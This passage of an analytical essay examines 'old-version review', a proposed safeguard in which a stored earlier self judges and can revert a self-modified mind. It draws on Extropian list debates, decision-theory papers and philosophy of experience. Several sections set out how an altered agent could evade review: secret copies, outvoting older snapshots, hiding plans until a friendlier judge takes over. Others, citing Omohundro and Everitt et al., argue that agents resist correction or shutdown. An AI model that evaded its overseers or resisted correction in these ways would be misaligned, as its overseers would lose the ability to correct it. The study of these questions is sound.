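# Review by an earlier self: a safeguard for minds that modify themselves, and the cost of going back

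## The proposal: waking an earlier self to judge a change

Old-version review is a safeguard for minds that can edit themselves. Such a mind stores a copy of itself before making a change, then lives with the change for a while. An independent system then wakes the copy, which examines what the mind has become. If the copy disapproves, the system replaces the altered mind with the copy; otherwise the altered mind carries on. Doug Bailey proposed the safeguard in early November 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, an e-mail forum for enthusiasts of human enhancement. The economist Robin Hanson coined the name a week later, while objecting to the idea, in *Re: Mind Survival Strategies* (1998).

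The proposal was meant mostly for uploads, human minds transferred to computers, which nobody has yet made. An upload could in principle rewrite its own tastes, goals and habits of thought. The difficulty is that someone who edits their own judgement may damage the ability they need to notice the damage, and may feel perfectly well afterwards. A person who injures a hand can still see the injury because their eyes are unharmed.

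John Clark, another subscriber, had described the trap in an October message quoted in J. Maxwell Legg's *Re: Mind machines, a badly neglected topic?* (1998). A person who fails at something difficult could swap the goal for an easy one, or skip the goal and install the feeling of pride directly. Anyone who finds this appalling could edit that opinion too, and would then think it a wonderful idea. Clark called this positive feedback, thought that no complex mechanism copes well with it, and offered it as a possible reason why we see no sign of extraterrestrial civilisations. Hanson (1998), replying on 2 November, doubted that explanation. To make civilisations even ten times rarer, he argued, self-alteration would have to destroy civilisation on nine planets out of ten and keep any successor from arising for a billion years. But he could imagine large fractions of a population succumbing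 to it.

Legg's own answer to Clark was mostly extracts about economics, one of which held that only intervention from outside can break a self-reinforcing loop such as poverty. Under Bailey's idea, the outside intervention comes from the same person as they were before the loop began.

### Who was talking

The Extropians were a movement centred in California. Max More defined them in *The Extropian Principles* (1998) as people who seek to increase "extropy", his word for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. According to Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000), More and a friend published the first issue of their magazine in 1988, in 50 copies, and the mailing list followed in 1991. Most members were radical libertarians, which helps explain why a safeguard without an outside authority would appeal to them.

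Bailey wrote from an address at the accounting firm Ernst & Young. Hal Finney, a programmer and a regular on the list, answered him first. Scott Badger, another subscriber, joined on the second day. Hanson was then a health-policy scholar at Berkeley, and the magazine's readers knew him for *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an essay on what cheap copying of minds would do to wages and to human values. By this group's standards, keeping one's former self on file as an examiner was a practical suggestion. That September, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) had spent two weeks debating the technological singularity with the novelist Vernor Vinge.

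### Bailey's procedure

Finney (1998) replied on the evening of 2 November and quoted Bailey's description. Bailey wanted two backups of the latest acceptable version of his mind. Finney's quotation describes one of them, which Bailey labelled "The Judge". It works like this:

1. A gatekeeper, an AI program separate from the mind, holds a copy of the latest version that the mind has found acceptable.
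2. The mind changes itself as it pleases for 24 hours.
3. The gatekeeper starts up the copy.
4. The copy scrutinises the mind as it now is, at the end of the day's changes.
5. If the copy approves, the gatekeeper writes the new mind over the copy. If the copy disapproves, the gatekeeper writes the copy over the new mind.
6. The cycle starts again from step 2.

In this report, the *earlier self* is the version stored before a change, and the *altered self* is the version that has been living since the change. The earlier self is called the *judge* while it carries out the examination. The *gatekeeper* holds the stored copy, wakes the judge and enforces the verdict. *Reversion* means replacing the altered self with an earlier self, and the *review interval* is the time from a change, or from the last accepted version, to the review. Bailey's judge is a *rolling judge* because each newly accepted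 version becomes the next judge, so yesterday's self always judges today's. A *fixed judge* stays the same throughout and is normally the original self. Bailey raised this alternative the next day.

The earlier self judges the change, but only a separate gatekeeper can reverse it. The gatekeeper needs a clock, custody of the earlier self's saved copy and the power to overwrite the altered self with that copy. It doesn't need an opinion about what a good mind is like. If the altered self had custody of the copy, a change that corrupted its judgement could also lead it to delete the copy before it could object.

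Bailey's wording doesn't specify whether, after a rejection, an untouched copy resumes life or the judge does, remembering the examination. An untouched copy would be exactly the mind that chose the change a day earlier, with no knowledge of the rejection, so it might well choose the same change and be rejected again, indefinitely. The gatekeeper would at least have to leave it a note about the rejection. Finney seems to have assumed that the judge carries on, because he worried that some judges would reject the altered self just to preserve their own train of thought.

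Bailey gave no criterion for what the judge should reject, only examples: "suicidal, psychotic, just plain 'weird'". Almost any judge would recognise the first two as breakdowns. But a mind can be weird because it is ill or because it has understood something, and a judge who may reject for weirdness alone can reject it in either case. The judge can also reject a change that the altered self is happy with, since Clark's victim is happy too. This power to overrule the altered self makes the procedure effective against Clark's loop, but it also causes most of the procedure's problems.

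Finney liked the idea, with reservations that he called "not very convincing". Somebody might slide into a narrow, rigid outlook from which only a shattering experience could free them, and the judge would reject that experience. Or a cult might draw somebody in so gradually that the judge, already partly converted, would help to enforce the new beliefs. The cult is a case of *drift*, in which steps that each look acceptable at their own review add up to a large change. Finney replied to both worries that gradual enlightenment could still get a person out. On his account of the theory, a change worth making "will still seem attractive the next morning", and giving up overnight upheavals may be worthwhile in the long run.

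By the next morning the discussion had turned to what should happen to the rejected self. Bailey, quoted in Badger (1998), named two obstacles. The first was that two identities exist at the moment of judgement and only one survives it. The second was that if the gatekeeper let the rejected self live, that self might set up its own review process, and the stored versions would soon exceed any possible memory capacity. Badger asked whether an altered self that liked how it had developed and foresaw the verdict would simply make a secure copy of itself and escape. Bailey (1998) agreed that it must not have the means to do so. The altered self would hold only "provisional rights" until it passed, and could not start a gatekeeper of its own.

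Badger had also asked whether the two selves talk to each other during the review. Bailey addressed only the rights, so "scrutinize" could mean inspecting the altered mind's workings, looking at what it did all day, or interviewing it, though a mind that has lost its reason may still do well in an interview.

### Whose twenty-four hours?

Bailey specified 24 hours of objective time, measured by an ordinary clock. Finney asked whether he meant subjective time, the time the mind experiences, since a day by the clock "might be a subjective century for you".

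The time a mind experiences equals clock time multiplied by the mind's speed relative to a human brain. A century contains about 36,500 days, so an upload running at 36,500 times human speed lives through a hundred years in one day of clock time, and the judge who wakes at the end of that day has missed them all. At 365 times human speed, the gap is a year. The two readings of Bailey's rule coincide only at human speed.

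If the rule instead required a review after each subjective day, the fast upload would need 36,500 reviews every calendar day, since it gets through 24 hours of experience in about 2.4 seconds. That is less absurd than it sounds, provided that the judge runs at the same speed, because an hour of careful examination would then take a tenth of a second by the clock.

If the worry is that a mind will change too much between reviews, Finney has the stronger argument, because a mind has more opportunity to change itself in a century of thought than in a day. Clock time matters too, because it limits how much business a human client can do with an altered self before the next review. The client can do very little in 2.4 seconds and a full day's business in 24 hours, however much the altered self lives through in that time. The interval between reviews therefore has one length for the mind and another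 for the people around it, and a rule that sets one determines the other only if the mind's speed is known.

### Undo buttons, supervisors and permission in advance

Old-version review is easy to confuse with simpler precautions, such as the backup Bailey described in a September message quoted in Finney (1998), *Re: Heuristics and Identity*. He imagined browsing a library of ready-made heuristics, or rules of thought, and having an agent install a new set in his uploaded mind. First he would copy his mind into temporary storage in case something went wrong. A backup works well when the altered self can recognise the problem, such as having become slow or forgetful. But only the altered self or the agent could restore the copy, and Bailey did not mention telling the agent to do so. In Clark's case, the altered self sees nothing to undo. In November, Bailey added a second person who could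 judge the change and act on that judgement.

One could give that power to a doctor, a friend or a government instead. An outside supervisor might well notice faults, including prejudices, that the earlier self shares with the altered self. But the earlier self has the standards by which the person chose to make the change. Bailey's gatekeeper is also an outside party, but it only enforces the verdict and has no part in reaching it. Review by an earlier self would have appealed strongly to people who counted self-direction among their principles, as Goertzel reports the Extropians did, because they would be submitting to discipline under their own authority.

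Another approach is to judge the change before making it. Bailey considered first simulating his mind with the new heuristics, but recognized that a completely accurate simulation would itself be a new intelligent being. Finney replied by citing Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which uploaded characters adopt "outlooks" that change how much weight different parts of their minds carry. Some outlooks reinforce themselves, so nobody who adopts one can reconsider it. The characters therefore run crude simulations beforehand, which are good enough to identify most of the dangers.

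Michael Lorrey (1998) proposed a more elaborate version to the list on 3 November. The original self decides what it wants to become and fills a simulated world with copies of itself, which edit themselves, combine and compete. Copies that rank badly against the goals tend to die early. When a copy attains the goals, the original overwrites itself with that copy. Badger preferred a set of, say, twenty-five sub-identities that could change one another only by persuasion, while the original alone kept executive control. Michael Fitzgerald (1998) replied that a mind that changes through persuasive argument looks much like an ordinary human being.

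These schemes judge a forecast or a copy tested in isolation. Bailey's judge meets the actual altered self after it has lived for a day, which provides better evidence, but by then the altered self has already been out in the world. Lorrey's method avoids that, but it depends heavily on the goals the original wrote down at the start. A copy could meet them all and still be someone the original would be horrified to become.

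All of these methods also differ from *repair forward*, which means correcting the altered self while keeping what it has learned and done. In Bailey's basic procedure, the judge can't choose repair and must accept or reject the new mind as a whole. If a person spends the day learning Greek and also acquires one delusion, rejecting the new mind to remove the delusion erases the Greek too.

### Hanson's objection

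Hanson joined the discussion on 9 November, arguing that a person needs more than a day to find out whether a change is good, and that friends, colleagues and customers deal with the altered self in the meantime. A longer wait therefore helps the earlier self judge the change well but makes rejecting it more disruptive.

He blamed the mistake on "an unrealistic degree of individuality" in Bailey's picture, in which a mind could rewind itself as though nobody else had been present. He still accepted that old-version review had a place if a person used it rarely.

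In reply, Finney (1998) granted the point for longer reviews but defended the daily one. As he understood it, the daily check guards against taking on a new worldview overnight, which is rare now but might become common once people can manipulate brain states directly. His nearest present-day examples were religious conversion and very powerful drug experiences. He admitted that such changes may be good for the person, even though the self from the day before would often have refused them. Daily review therefore commits a person to changing gradually.

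This retreat is sensible, but it gives up a good deal. If reviews happen more than once a month, a change whose harm takes a month to show will pass its first review. Under Bailey's rule, the altered self then replaces the backup, the only judge who remembers life without the change, so nobody can consult that earlier self when the harm appears. A month-long interval would avoid this problem, but the drawbacks Hanson described would grow for thirty days before the review. Bailey (1998), writing an hour after Finney, accepted those drawbacks. He compared review to buying government bonds, and tinkering with one's own mind without it to speculating on an unpredictable start-up.

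## Which earlier self should judge, and how the altered self could defeat it

Bailey's daily review compares each version of a mind only with the version from the day before. It can catch an overnight collapse, but the previous day's self doesn't know where the mind started. A fixed judge would, because it is the original self.

### A year of small steps

Suppose we could measure the difference between two minds, and a judge accepts any altered self that differs from it by 1 unit or less. Under a rolling judge, a mind that moves 1 unit a day in the same direction passes every review and finishes the year 365 units from its starting point, even though all 365 judges applied their standard correctly.

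Many changes have no consistent direction. If each day's step is equally likely to go forwards or backwards, most of the steps cancel out. After *n* such steps, the root-mean-square distance from the start is the square root of *n*, so a year of random steps typically takes the mind about 19 units away.

The original self could judge instead, with a limit of 10 units of total difference, ten times what each daily judge allows. The mind that keeps moving one way reaches that limit by day 10, and the original rejects its next step. The wandering mind takes 121 days on average to exceed the limit for the first time.

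Most real influences probably lie somewhere between steady movement in one direction and a random walk. Suppose the mind moves one unit forwards on 55 days in a hundred and one unit backwards on the other 45. It gains a tenth of a unit a day on average, or 36.5 units over the year, nearly twice the 19 that chance alone would typically produce. A rolling judge could not detect that bias, because it sees only a single day's step.

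The sums so far also make the generous assumption that every judge is equally strict, when a change to a mind can also alter its strictness. If each accepted version is 1 per cent more permissive than the one before, the furthest the mind can travel in a year rises from 365 units to nearly 3,700. If each is instead 1 per cent stricter, the mind can never travel more than 100 units in total, however long the reviews continue.

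The argument against the rolling judge assumes only that a judge lets small differences pass and that small differences can add up. It doesn't depend on measuring minds in units, which nobody can do, or on two minds differing in only one respect.

### Gandhi's pills and Finney's cult

*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (Alexander, 2012), an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a well-known illustration. Gandhi refuses a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer, because he is a pacifist and can see that people would die. Somebody then offers him a million dollars to take a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by 1 per cent. He accepts, because with 99 per cent of his pacifism he would still be very unlikely to hurt anybody, and he could give the money to charity. He then gets the same offer again and again.

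On reflection, the original Gandhi might be willing to take five pills and no more. But a Gandhi with 95 per cent of the original reluctance decides about the sixth pill, and he minds the next loss a little less. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor 5 per cent more murderous than himself, the 95-per-cent Gandhi goes down to 90, the 90-per-cent Gandhi goes down to 85, and the series ends with a killer. Refusing the first pill would prevent this, but it seems odd to turn down a million dollars to avoid a change that hardly anybody could notice.

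Alexander's Gandhi decides in advance and has no backup. Adding Bailey's rolling judge wouldn't save him. At one pill a day, each judge wakes to find a successor who is 1 per cent less reluctant to kill and a million dollars richer, which the judge can easily tolerate. The judge would object only if Gandhi took more than five pills between reviews. The original Gandhi, as a fixed judge, would allow only five pills in total. His successor can't take over as judge, because the 95-per-cent Gandhi would draw the line at 90. The philosopher Suber (2002) opens *Saving Machines From Themselves* by asking whether people who could modify their own deep structure would trust themselves to use the power, and Gandhi could reasonably trust himself to take five pills but not to decide about a sixth.

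The passage of time can change a person's judgment, as the pill does. Alexander describes playing a computer game in the evening and meaning to stop at midnight. At midnight ten more minutes seem harmless, at 12:10 they seem harmless again, and he is still playing at sunrise. He attributes this to hyperbolic discounting, the habit of valuing the next few minutes very highly and everything after them about equally. No single extension is a serious mistake, and each later self has as much reason to allow another as the self before.

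Finney's case of the cult is worse in one respect, because the review continues after the judge has joined the cult. Suppose a person becomes a full believer over a hundred days, changing by one unit a day. On the hundred and first day, an old friend talks to him, he sees the cult for what it is, and by evening he wants to leave. The gatekeeper then wakes yesterday's self, a full believer, who rejects him as an apostate. The safeguard therefore makes him leave as slowly as he joined, when he could otherwise have left that night.

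With these numbers, the gradual awakening that Finney hoped for would still work, since each day's small doubts would pass review over a hundred days. But a real cult is unlikely to leave a doubter alone for that long. A fixed judge does better both when the mind is being drawn into the cult and when it is leaving. It would have objected soon after day 10, and it would approve a sudden departure, because leaving brings the mind back towards the original.

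The rolling judge therefore limits how fast a mind changes, while the fixed judge limits how far it can move from its starting point. Finney defends the daily check on the grounds that it commits a person to gradual change, which is only a limit on speed. A limit on distance would restrict improvements too. Somebody who first stored a copy at twenty would still need the twenty-year-old's approval at sixty, and the twenty-year-old may not understand the changes he is judging. The fixed judge also preserves whatever was wrong on the day of the first backup. If the person had already joined the cult by then, the original self would always defend it, whereas a rolling judge would at least let someone leave if their doubts grew slowly.

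To keep the judge fixed, the gatekeeper would also have to restore it from an untouched copy for every review. Each review teaches the original self something about what it might become, and a judge who remembered a hundred reviews would no longer be the person who made the first backup. The drawback is that the restored judge would never get better at judging.

### Why an altered self would want to escape

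A standard argument about artificial agents suggests that the altered self wouldn't wait quietly for the verdict. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how desirable the agent finds it. An agent deciding whether to change its goals has to judge the change by its current goals, but its future self will pursue whatever goals it has then. So if the agent cares about books and is about to become indifferent to them, it can expect fewer books, which is a loss by its present standard.

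The book example comes from Omohundro's conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A book-loving agent picks up the goal of burning books, through a random fault or an arsonist's suggestion, and then works against everything it used to want. Omohundro allowed three exceptions to the rule that agents guard their goals. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the agent for every moment its stored utility function has the value zero. An agent very short of storage might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. An agent might also add a taste for retribution, and show others that it has done so, to deter them from harming it.

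Omohundro considered the first two unlikely and the third more interesting. Review by an earlier version would undermine the third, because a threat won't deter anyone who knows that the earlier version may cancel it overnight.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form and looked for situations in which it fails. They concluded that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent's value function accounts for the consequences of self-modifications and uses the current utility function to evaluate the future. The value function is the agent's estimate of the total utility a course of action will bring, with utility at each successive step discounted by a further factor *γ* between 0 and 1.

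For an agent that meets both requirements, which the paper calls realistic, the value of an action at time *t* is roughly

*Q* = E[*u*ₜ + *γV*ₜ(*π*ₜ₊₁)]

E is the expected value, and *u*ₜ is the utility of the next step according to the agent's current utility function. The policy *π*ₜ₊₁ is the rule that will choose the agent's actions after the modification. *V*ₜ is the value of what that policy will do, also according to the current utility function. So the realistic agent accurately predicts how its successor will behave and judges that behaviour by its current goals. Two other kinds of agent each get one of these two parts wrong.

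| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later actions to follow | Attitude to changing itself | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | either the current or the changed policy | wants to | cares only about surviving to enjoy its new goal |
| Ignorant | its current utility function | the current policy | indifferent | damages itself by accident |
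| Realistic | its current utility function | the changed policy | avoids it | resists correction |

The paper's running example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug through which it can set its own utility to 1, the maximum, regardless of the game. Suppose it currently averages 0.5 a step and *γ* is 0.9, so the weights of all steps from now on add up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Without the change, the agent expects a total of 5. The hedonistic agent makes the change because it values it at 10, counting the utility of 1 that its future self will assign to every step. The ignorant agent assumes that it will go on playing as before, so it gets 5 in both cases and may make the change or not. The realistic agent predicts that its successor would have no reason to win. If the successor earns nothing after the present step, the change is worth 0.5, and the agent declines. Clark's man who skips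 the difficult goal and installs the feeling of pride makes the same choice as the hedonistic agent.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that an agent won't modify its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain in value. Everitt and colleagues proved a stronger result that doesn't require a strict gain. In their theorem, a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will make only essentially harmless changes, however it chooses between equally good options. The guarantee covers the actions the agent takes, not what a modified version might do in situations it should never reach.

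The theorem also assumes that the agent knows how its modifications will affect it, but someone installing a new way of thinking usually won't know this. Bailey's judge partly makes up for that ignorance, because the earlier self can apply the old standards to unforeseen effects once they have appeared.

But the altered self can be realistic too, and then the foresight that makes a mind careful before a change also makes it difficult to correct afterwards. If it anticipates reversion and judges the future by its new utility function, going back looks as bad to it as a harmful change would have looked to the earlier self. Everitt and colleagues list a similar drawback of realistic agents, which will resist if the designers got the original goal wrong and want to correct it. Their model leaves out the case in which somebody else changes the agent back, though they remark that the chess agent,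 having exploited the bug, only needs to make sure that nobody restores its old utility function. Bailey's altered self is in much the same position on its first evening.

The altered self may also have a simpler motive. Omohundro expected a chess robot to resist being switched off because it can't play chess when it is off. The altered self ends if it is reverted, so it has a reason to avoid rejection even if it shares nearly all the judge's goals.

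These theorems and arguments are about ideal agents, and human minds are much less consistent. An upload whose only change is that it has learned Greek might submit to review willingly, and might even feel bound by the promise it made beforehand. The more a mind's values change, the stronger its motive to escape should be, so the judge can expect the least cooperation when there is the most to find. Some altered selves with nothing wrong with them will also want to escape, if they expect the judge to be unable to appreciate what they have become.

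### The secret copy and provisional rights

The simplest way for the altered self to escape is to copy itself secretly, a possibility Badger raised. Badger concluded that only the older self could have the power to copy or overwrite, and Bailey's provisional rights make this a rule about legal and technical standing. The gatekeeper would have to impose the rule before the change, because the altered self could have reasons to refuse it afterwards.

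A restriction of this kind has to cover anything that does the same job as a copy, because denying the altered self a gatekeeper of its own is no use if it can ask somebody else to provide one. Omohundro doubted that barriers would restrain a capable system for long, because a system with a reason to get past a barrier will treat it as a problem to solve. Bailey's altered self is only a day old and may be no cleverer than its judge, so his scheme is safer than that warning implies. It gets less safe as the changes become more ambitious, and people would presumably adopt the scheme to attempt ambitious changes.

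Provisional rights also make the trial less informative. The judge wants to know how the altered self will behave with the full powers of a person, but has only seen it on probation, when it is likely to behave well because it knows it is being judged. And if the altered self can't make a backup, an ordinary hardware failure could destroy it before anybody has judged it.

### Waiting until the judge agrees

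In the message in which he proposed provisional rights, Bailey also described a way round his own safeguard that requires no copy. On Monday the mind makes a modest change that leaves it wanting a drastic one. It knows that Sunday's self would reject the drastic change, so it waits. That night Sunday's self examines it, finds little to object to and approves, and the gatekeeper replaces the backup with Monday's self. On Tuesday the mind makes the drastic change, and that night the judge is Monday's self, who already wanted it.

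In the units used earlier, Monday's step might be 1 and Tuesday's 100. This manoeuvre covers in two days a distance that drift would take a hundred days to cover. It therefore defeats even Finney's modest case for daily review. A rolling judge keeps change gradual only if each version dislikes sudden change, and Monday's alteration may have removed that dislike.

Bailey hoped that the backup might have some way to learn what the new self intended. Interviews wouldn't be enough, since the altered self has reason to give reassuring answers. The gatekeeper could also copy some of the altered self's memories into the judge. Bailey suggested copying memories a week later, but to help a restored self remember its dealings with other people. He warned that such memories would carry the new mind's perspective. A judge who received them may therefore remember the altered self's plan as a good idea.

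Even with perfect access to intentions, the review would miss a harder case, in which the altered self might pass honestly and think of the drastic change the next morning. On Monday night it had no plan to discover, only an outlook from which the plan would later seem attractive, and by Tuesday the judge has that outlook too. Bailey thought this would compromise the entire arrangement. That may be slightly too strong, because Tuesday's judge has not yet had the idea and could still be shocked by it. But Sunday's self, which could best have warned against the change, no longer exists.

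### Judgement by the original self

Bailey's remedy was to bring back the original self at regular intervals. He called his first procedure a "one tier judgement approach", which suggests that he meant to add the original's review to the daily one and not to replace it. He labelled the original self t0 and its successors t1, t2 and so on, one for each period. The scheme works as follows:

1. The gatekeeper archives t0 and never overwrites it.
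2. The mind experiments on itself for one period and becomes t1.
3. t0 wakes and judges t1. If it approves, t1 carries on living and the gatekeeper archives that version.
4. The mind experiments for another period and becomes t2.
5. t0 wakes again and judges t2 directly, whatever t1 would have thought of it.
6. If t0 rejects t2, it can begin again with either t0 or t1.

Monday's self can still pass its review by hiding its plan to make the change later, but passing no longer makes it the judge of later versions. When it carries out the plan, it faces the same judge it was trying to avoid. To succeed, it would have to hide the results at every later review or escape altogether.

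To choose between restarting from t1 and restarting from t0 in the last step, t0 has to work out when the trouble began, as well as whether it dislikes the result. Restarting from t1 saves everything the mind learned in the first period, and t0 has already approved that version. But t1 also turned into t2. If t2 went wrong because of something that happened in the second period, such as a bad experiment or an unlucky encounter, t1 is a sensible place to begin again. If t1 was already planning the drastic change when t0 approved it, restarting from t1 brings back a mind with the same plan. Restarting from t0 avoids that but loses two periods of life.

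After many periods, the archive can help t0 find where a fault began. Suppose that t0 rejects the 365th version and that the gatekeeper has kept all the others. If the fault has been present in every version since it first appeared, and t0 can recognise it, t0 can examine the middle version, discard the half that doesn't contain the fault's first appearance, and repeat. Nine examinations would be enough for a year of daily versions. The method fails if the fault came and went, or if it lay hidden for months as an intention. In the second case, t0 would find when the fault became visible and restart from a version that already had it.

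The scheme also leaves the altered self's rights unsettled. They were supposed to be provisional until it passed, but it never finally passes if the judge returns every period. It could remain on probation for life, with no power to make copies or set up a gatekeeper, even after t0 had approved it twenty times. Or it could gain full rights at its first approval, which would give it the means to escape while it still had a reason to. Bailey didn't say which he preferred. He thought the biggest danger was that t0 might not understand the good points of a much later version and so place "an absolute limitation" on his development.

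### Votes and vetoes for many snapshots

A later proposal on LessWrong was meant to avoid relying on a single judge. The person keeps snapshots of themselves from different points in their development, and these snapshots can veto any new modification. The outcome depends on how many snapshots it takes to block a change, and both of the obvious thresholds fail.

Suppose every accepted version gets a vote and the majority decides. An altered self that wants control can propose a series of innocuous changes that the older snapshots have no reason to oppose. Each accepted change adds a version that shares the altered self's aims. At one change a day, eleven days are enough to outvote ten old snapshots, and the new majority can then vote to erase them. If the rules require nine votes in ten, the plan takes ninety days. No step looks dangerous, and the same sequence of votes could come from an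 honestly improving person whose recent selves agree with one another because they are right.

If any single snapshot can block a change, new versions can't outvote old ones. But the snapshot most conservative about a change then decides whether it happens, and adding snapshots can only tighten the restriction. For example, if minds lie along a line with the original at 0, and every snapshot tolerates a difference of up to 10, the original alone would permit anything from −10 to 10. Once the mind has moved to 10 and stored a snapshot there, the new snapshot permits only 0 to 20. Both must agree, so the mind is now limited to the range from 0 to 10. Storing the second snapshot has ruled out everything below 0, which is half of what the original would allow.

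One could give the older versions a veto that newer versions can't outvote or remove. But if the older versions include the original, this is Bailey's t0 scheme with a few more judges, and it also tends to keep a mind near its starting point.

### Precommitment and escrow

Alexander's Gandhi has no gatekeeper, so he has to bind his successors by other means. Alexander advises fencing off part of the slope at a Schelling point, an arbitrarily placed boundary that takes on special value as a dividing line. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills. If he didn't trust his oath, he could leave his most prized possessions with a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth. Both are forms of precommitment, which means making a later choice less attractive or impossible for oneself. The arrangement with the friend is also a form of escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable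 and disposes of it according to agreed conditions.

If these devices work, they prevent the unwanted change, so nobody has to judge a finished mind or erase one, as in old-version review. But each depends on something in the 95-per-cent Gandhi that the pills have not changed. The oath restrains him only if he still cares about keeping oaths, and the possessions only if he values them more than what he would gain by taking more pills. The next five pills alone would bring him 5 million dollars. Alexander's pills affect only Gandhi's reluctance to murder, so both conditions could be met.

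A mind that can edit itself freely may not go on caring about what it staked. Money seems a good stake because almost any later self will have a use for it, but people do sometimes stop caring about money, and an upload might do so deliberately. If the altered self can delete its attachment to the property in escrow, it can break the agreement without minding the loss. The stake therefore has to appeal to a value that the planned change won't affect, and the person has to know in advance which values those are. They can make a fair guess before trying out a slightly better memory, but not before replacing their whole outlook.

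The friend also needs to be able to tell whether Gandhi has broken the agreement, so escrow works best when the condition is an observable act. Pills are easy to count, but it would be much harder to hold a person's savings on condition that they remain a pacifist, because the friend would have to judge whether their values had changed when they had a financial reason to lie about it.

Finney also mentioned that subtle modifications to the brain might commit a person to gradual change, but he thought review by an earlier self was conceptually simpler. A built-in restraint would need no judge, but it would be part of the mind it is supposed to restrain. Omohundro considered giving a system a revulsion against altering its own code but didn't expect it to work, because a system with good reasons to change would look for a way to get the effect of the change without triggering the revulsion.

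The remaining option is to put enforcement outside the altered self and give it no say. The LessWrong essay *Ethical Injunctions* argues that an AI's built-in shutdown should work this way, happening automatically without giving the goal system another chance to work out whether it is a good idea. Bailey's gatekeeper is also outside the altered self's control. It is in effect an escrow agent holding an entire earlier self, which it can restore even if the altered self no longer values anything the earlier one did.

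However, an outside enforcer must also stay the same. Hanson pointed out that a person's close friends will be changing too, so the friend who holds Gandhi's possessions may be taking the same pills. By the sixth pill, such a friend might see no harm in it and hand everything back. A program with no opinions about pacifism would be safer than a friend, provided that Gandhi couldn't edit the program.

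Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, formalizes a similar dependence. Perrier argues that modification always requires something outside the operation, and represents this as whatever commutes with the update, meaning that the two can be applied in either order with the same result. When self-modification extends to that outside part, the self-referential structure collapses. The mathematics concerns artificial superintelligence rather than Bailey's uploads, but the parallel is close. Bailey's mind can rewrite anything in itself and still face review, as long as it can't also rewrite the stored copy or the gatekeeper, which would let it choose its own judge.

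## Whether an earlier self can judge a mind it has not been

Suppose the gatekeeper is secure, the altered self cooperates, and the original self wakes up to judge it. The judge may still not understand what it is looking at. The objection goes like this:

1. Nobody can judge whether a way of being is good without having lived it.
2. The earlier self has never lived as the altered self.
3. So the earlier self's verdict on the altered self carries little weight.

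The earlier self's experience of the altered self's life varies a lot. After one ordinary day, it has missed only that day, but after forty years or one drastic edit, it may know very little of that life. The harder question is whether judging requires first-hand experience at all.

### Judges who know both states

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill proposed that people who have experienced two pleasures can judge whether one is better, not merely greater in amount. The better pleasure is the one that all or almost all of them prefer, even knowing that it brings more discontent, and wouldn't give up for any quantity of the other. If a fool or a pig disagrees, Mill wrote, it is because "they only know their own side of the question". If the experienced judges differ, the majority decides.

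By this test, Bailey chose the wrong judge. The altered self remembers life before the change and is living the life after it, while the earlier self knows only the life before. If experience of both qualifies a judge, the altered self should decide whether to go back, and an ordinary backup already lets it do that.

But Clark's man, who swapped a difficult goal for the feeling of pride, has also lived both ways, and he prefers the second. Mill faced a similar problem with people who are enthusiastic about everything noble when young but become lazy and selfish as they age. He denied that they choose the lower pleasures over the higher ones. He thought the capacity for nobler feelings dies easily from lack of use, and that these people had already lost it. So a competent judge must have experienced both states and still be able to enjoy both.

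That condition can disqualify the altered self too. Suppose an upload deletes its love of music to make time for mathematics. It remembers that it cried at a concert, but a recording of that concert no longer moves it. The earlier self still loves music but has never felt what the altered self feels about mathematics. Neither is a competent judge by Mill's standard. The condition is also easy to abuse, because anyone who dislikes an experienced judge's answer can claim that the judge has lost the capacity for the alternative. We would need separate evidence of the loss, such as the altered self's indifference to the recording.

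Mill asked his judges only which way of life is more agreeable, apart from its morality and its consequences. Gandhi can reject a successor who murders people without knowing what it is like to be a murderer.

Plato used a similar test in Book IX of the *Republic*, where lovers of wisdom, honour and money each call their own life the most pleasant. McAleer explains in *The Republic's Second Question Answered* that Socrates lets the philosopher decide because judging takes experience, reason and argument, and only the philosopher has tasted all three kinds of pleasure. In Jowett's translation, the lover of wisdom has a "double experience" that the lover of gain lacks. McAleer doubts that philosophers know much about being honoured, given how badly Socrates says the public thinks of them. An earlier self could make the same mistake by assuming that it knows what the new state is like because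 it has experienced a mild version, such as a good day at work.

Even real experience may mislead. Lee Franklin suggests that Plato's argument makes sense if we treat the experience of pleasure as a fallible gauge of how pleasant something actually is. An edit to the mind could alter that gauge, and the earlier self could then learn very little from the altered self's satisfaction.

Plato also provides a counterexample to the idea that a judge must have lived the life being judged. Earlier in Book IX, Socrates asks for a judge to compare the philosopher's life with the tyrant's, someone who can enter a person's character in thought and see through the tyrant's façade. McAleer comments that such a judge can assess a drug addict's life without becoming an addict. Plato could allow this because his philosopher knows the Forms, which Plato believed were the perfect standards behind ordinary things.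 Bailey's judge doesn't have that knowledge, but it does know what addiction does to people, which is usually enough to judge an addict's life.

### What only the experience can teach

The philosopher L. A. Paul has done the most to revive the case for first-hand experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains her account, which comes from her 2014 book of the same name. An experience transforms a person epistemically if it teaches them what something is like and they could not have learned this without it. It transforms them personally if it changes their core preferences, goals or way of dealing with the world. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is probably only an epistemic transformation, while having a child, Paul's main example, is both kinds.

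Paul, in *The Transformative Experience*, imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of well-treated farm animals. All your friends and relatives have already become vampires, and they say it is fabulous. They have lived both ways, as Mill required, but the change may have given them a taste for being vampires. Descriptions don't help much either. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of durian, a fruit that people say smells like dead rats. Somebody who has heard this still doesn't know what durian tastes like or whether they would enjoy it.

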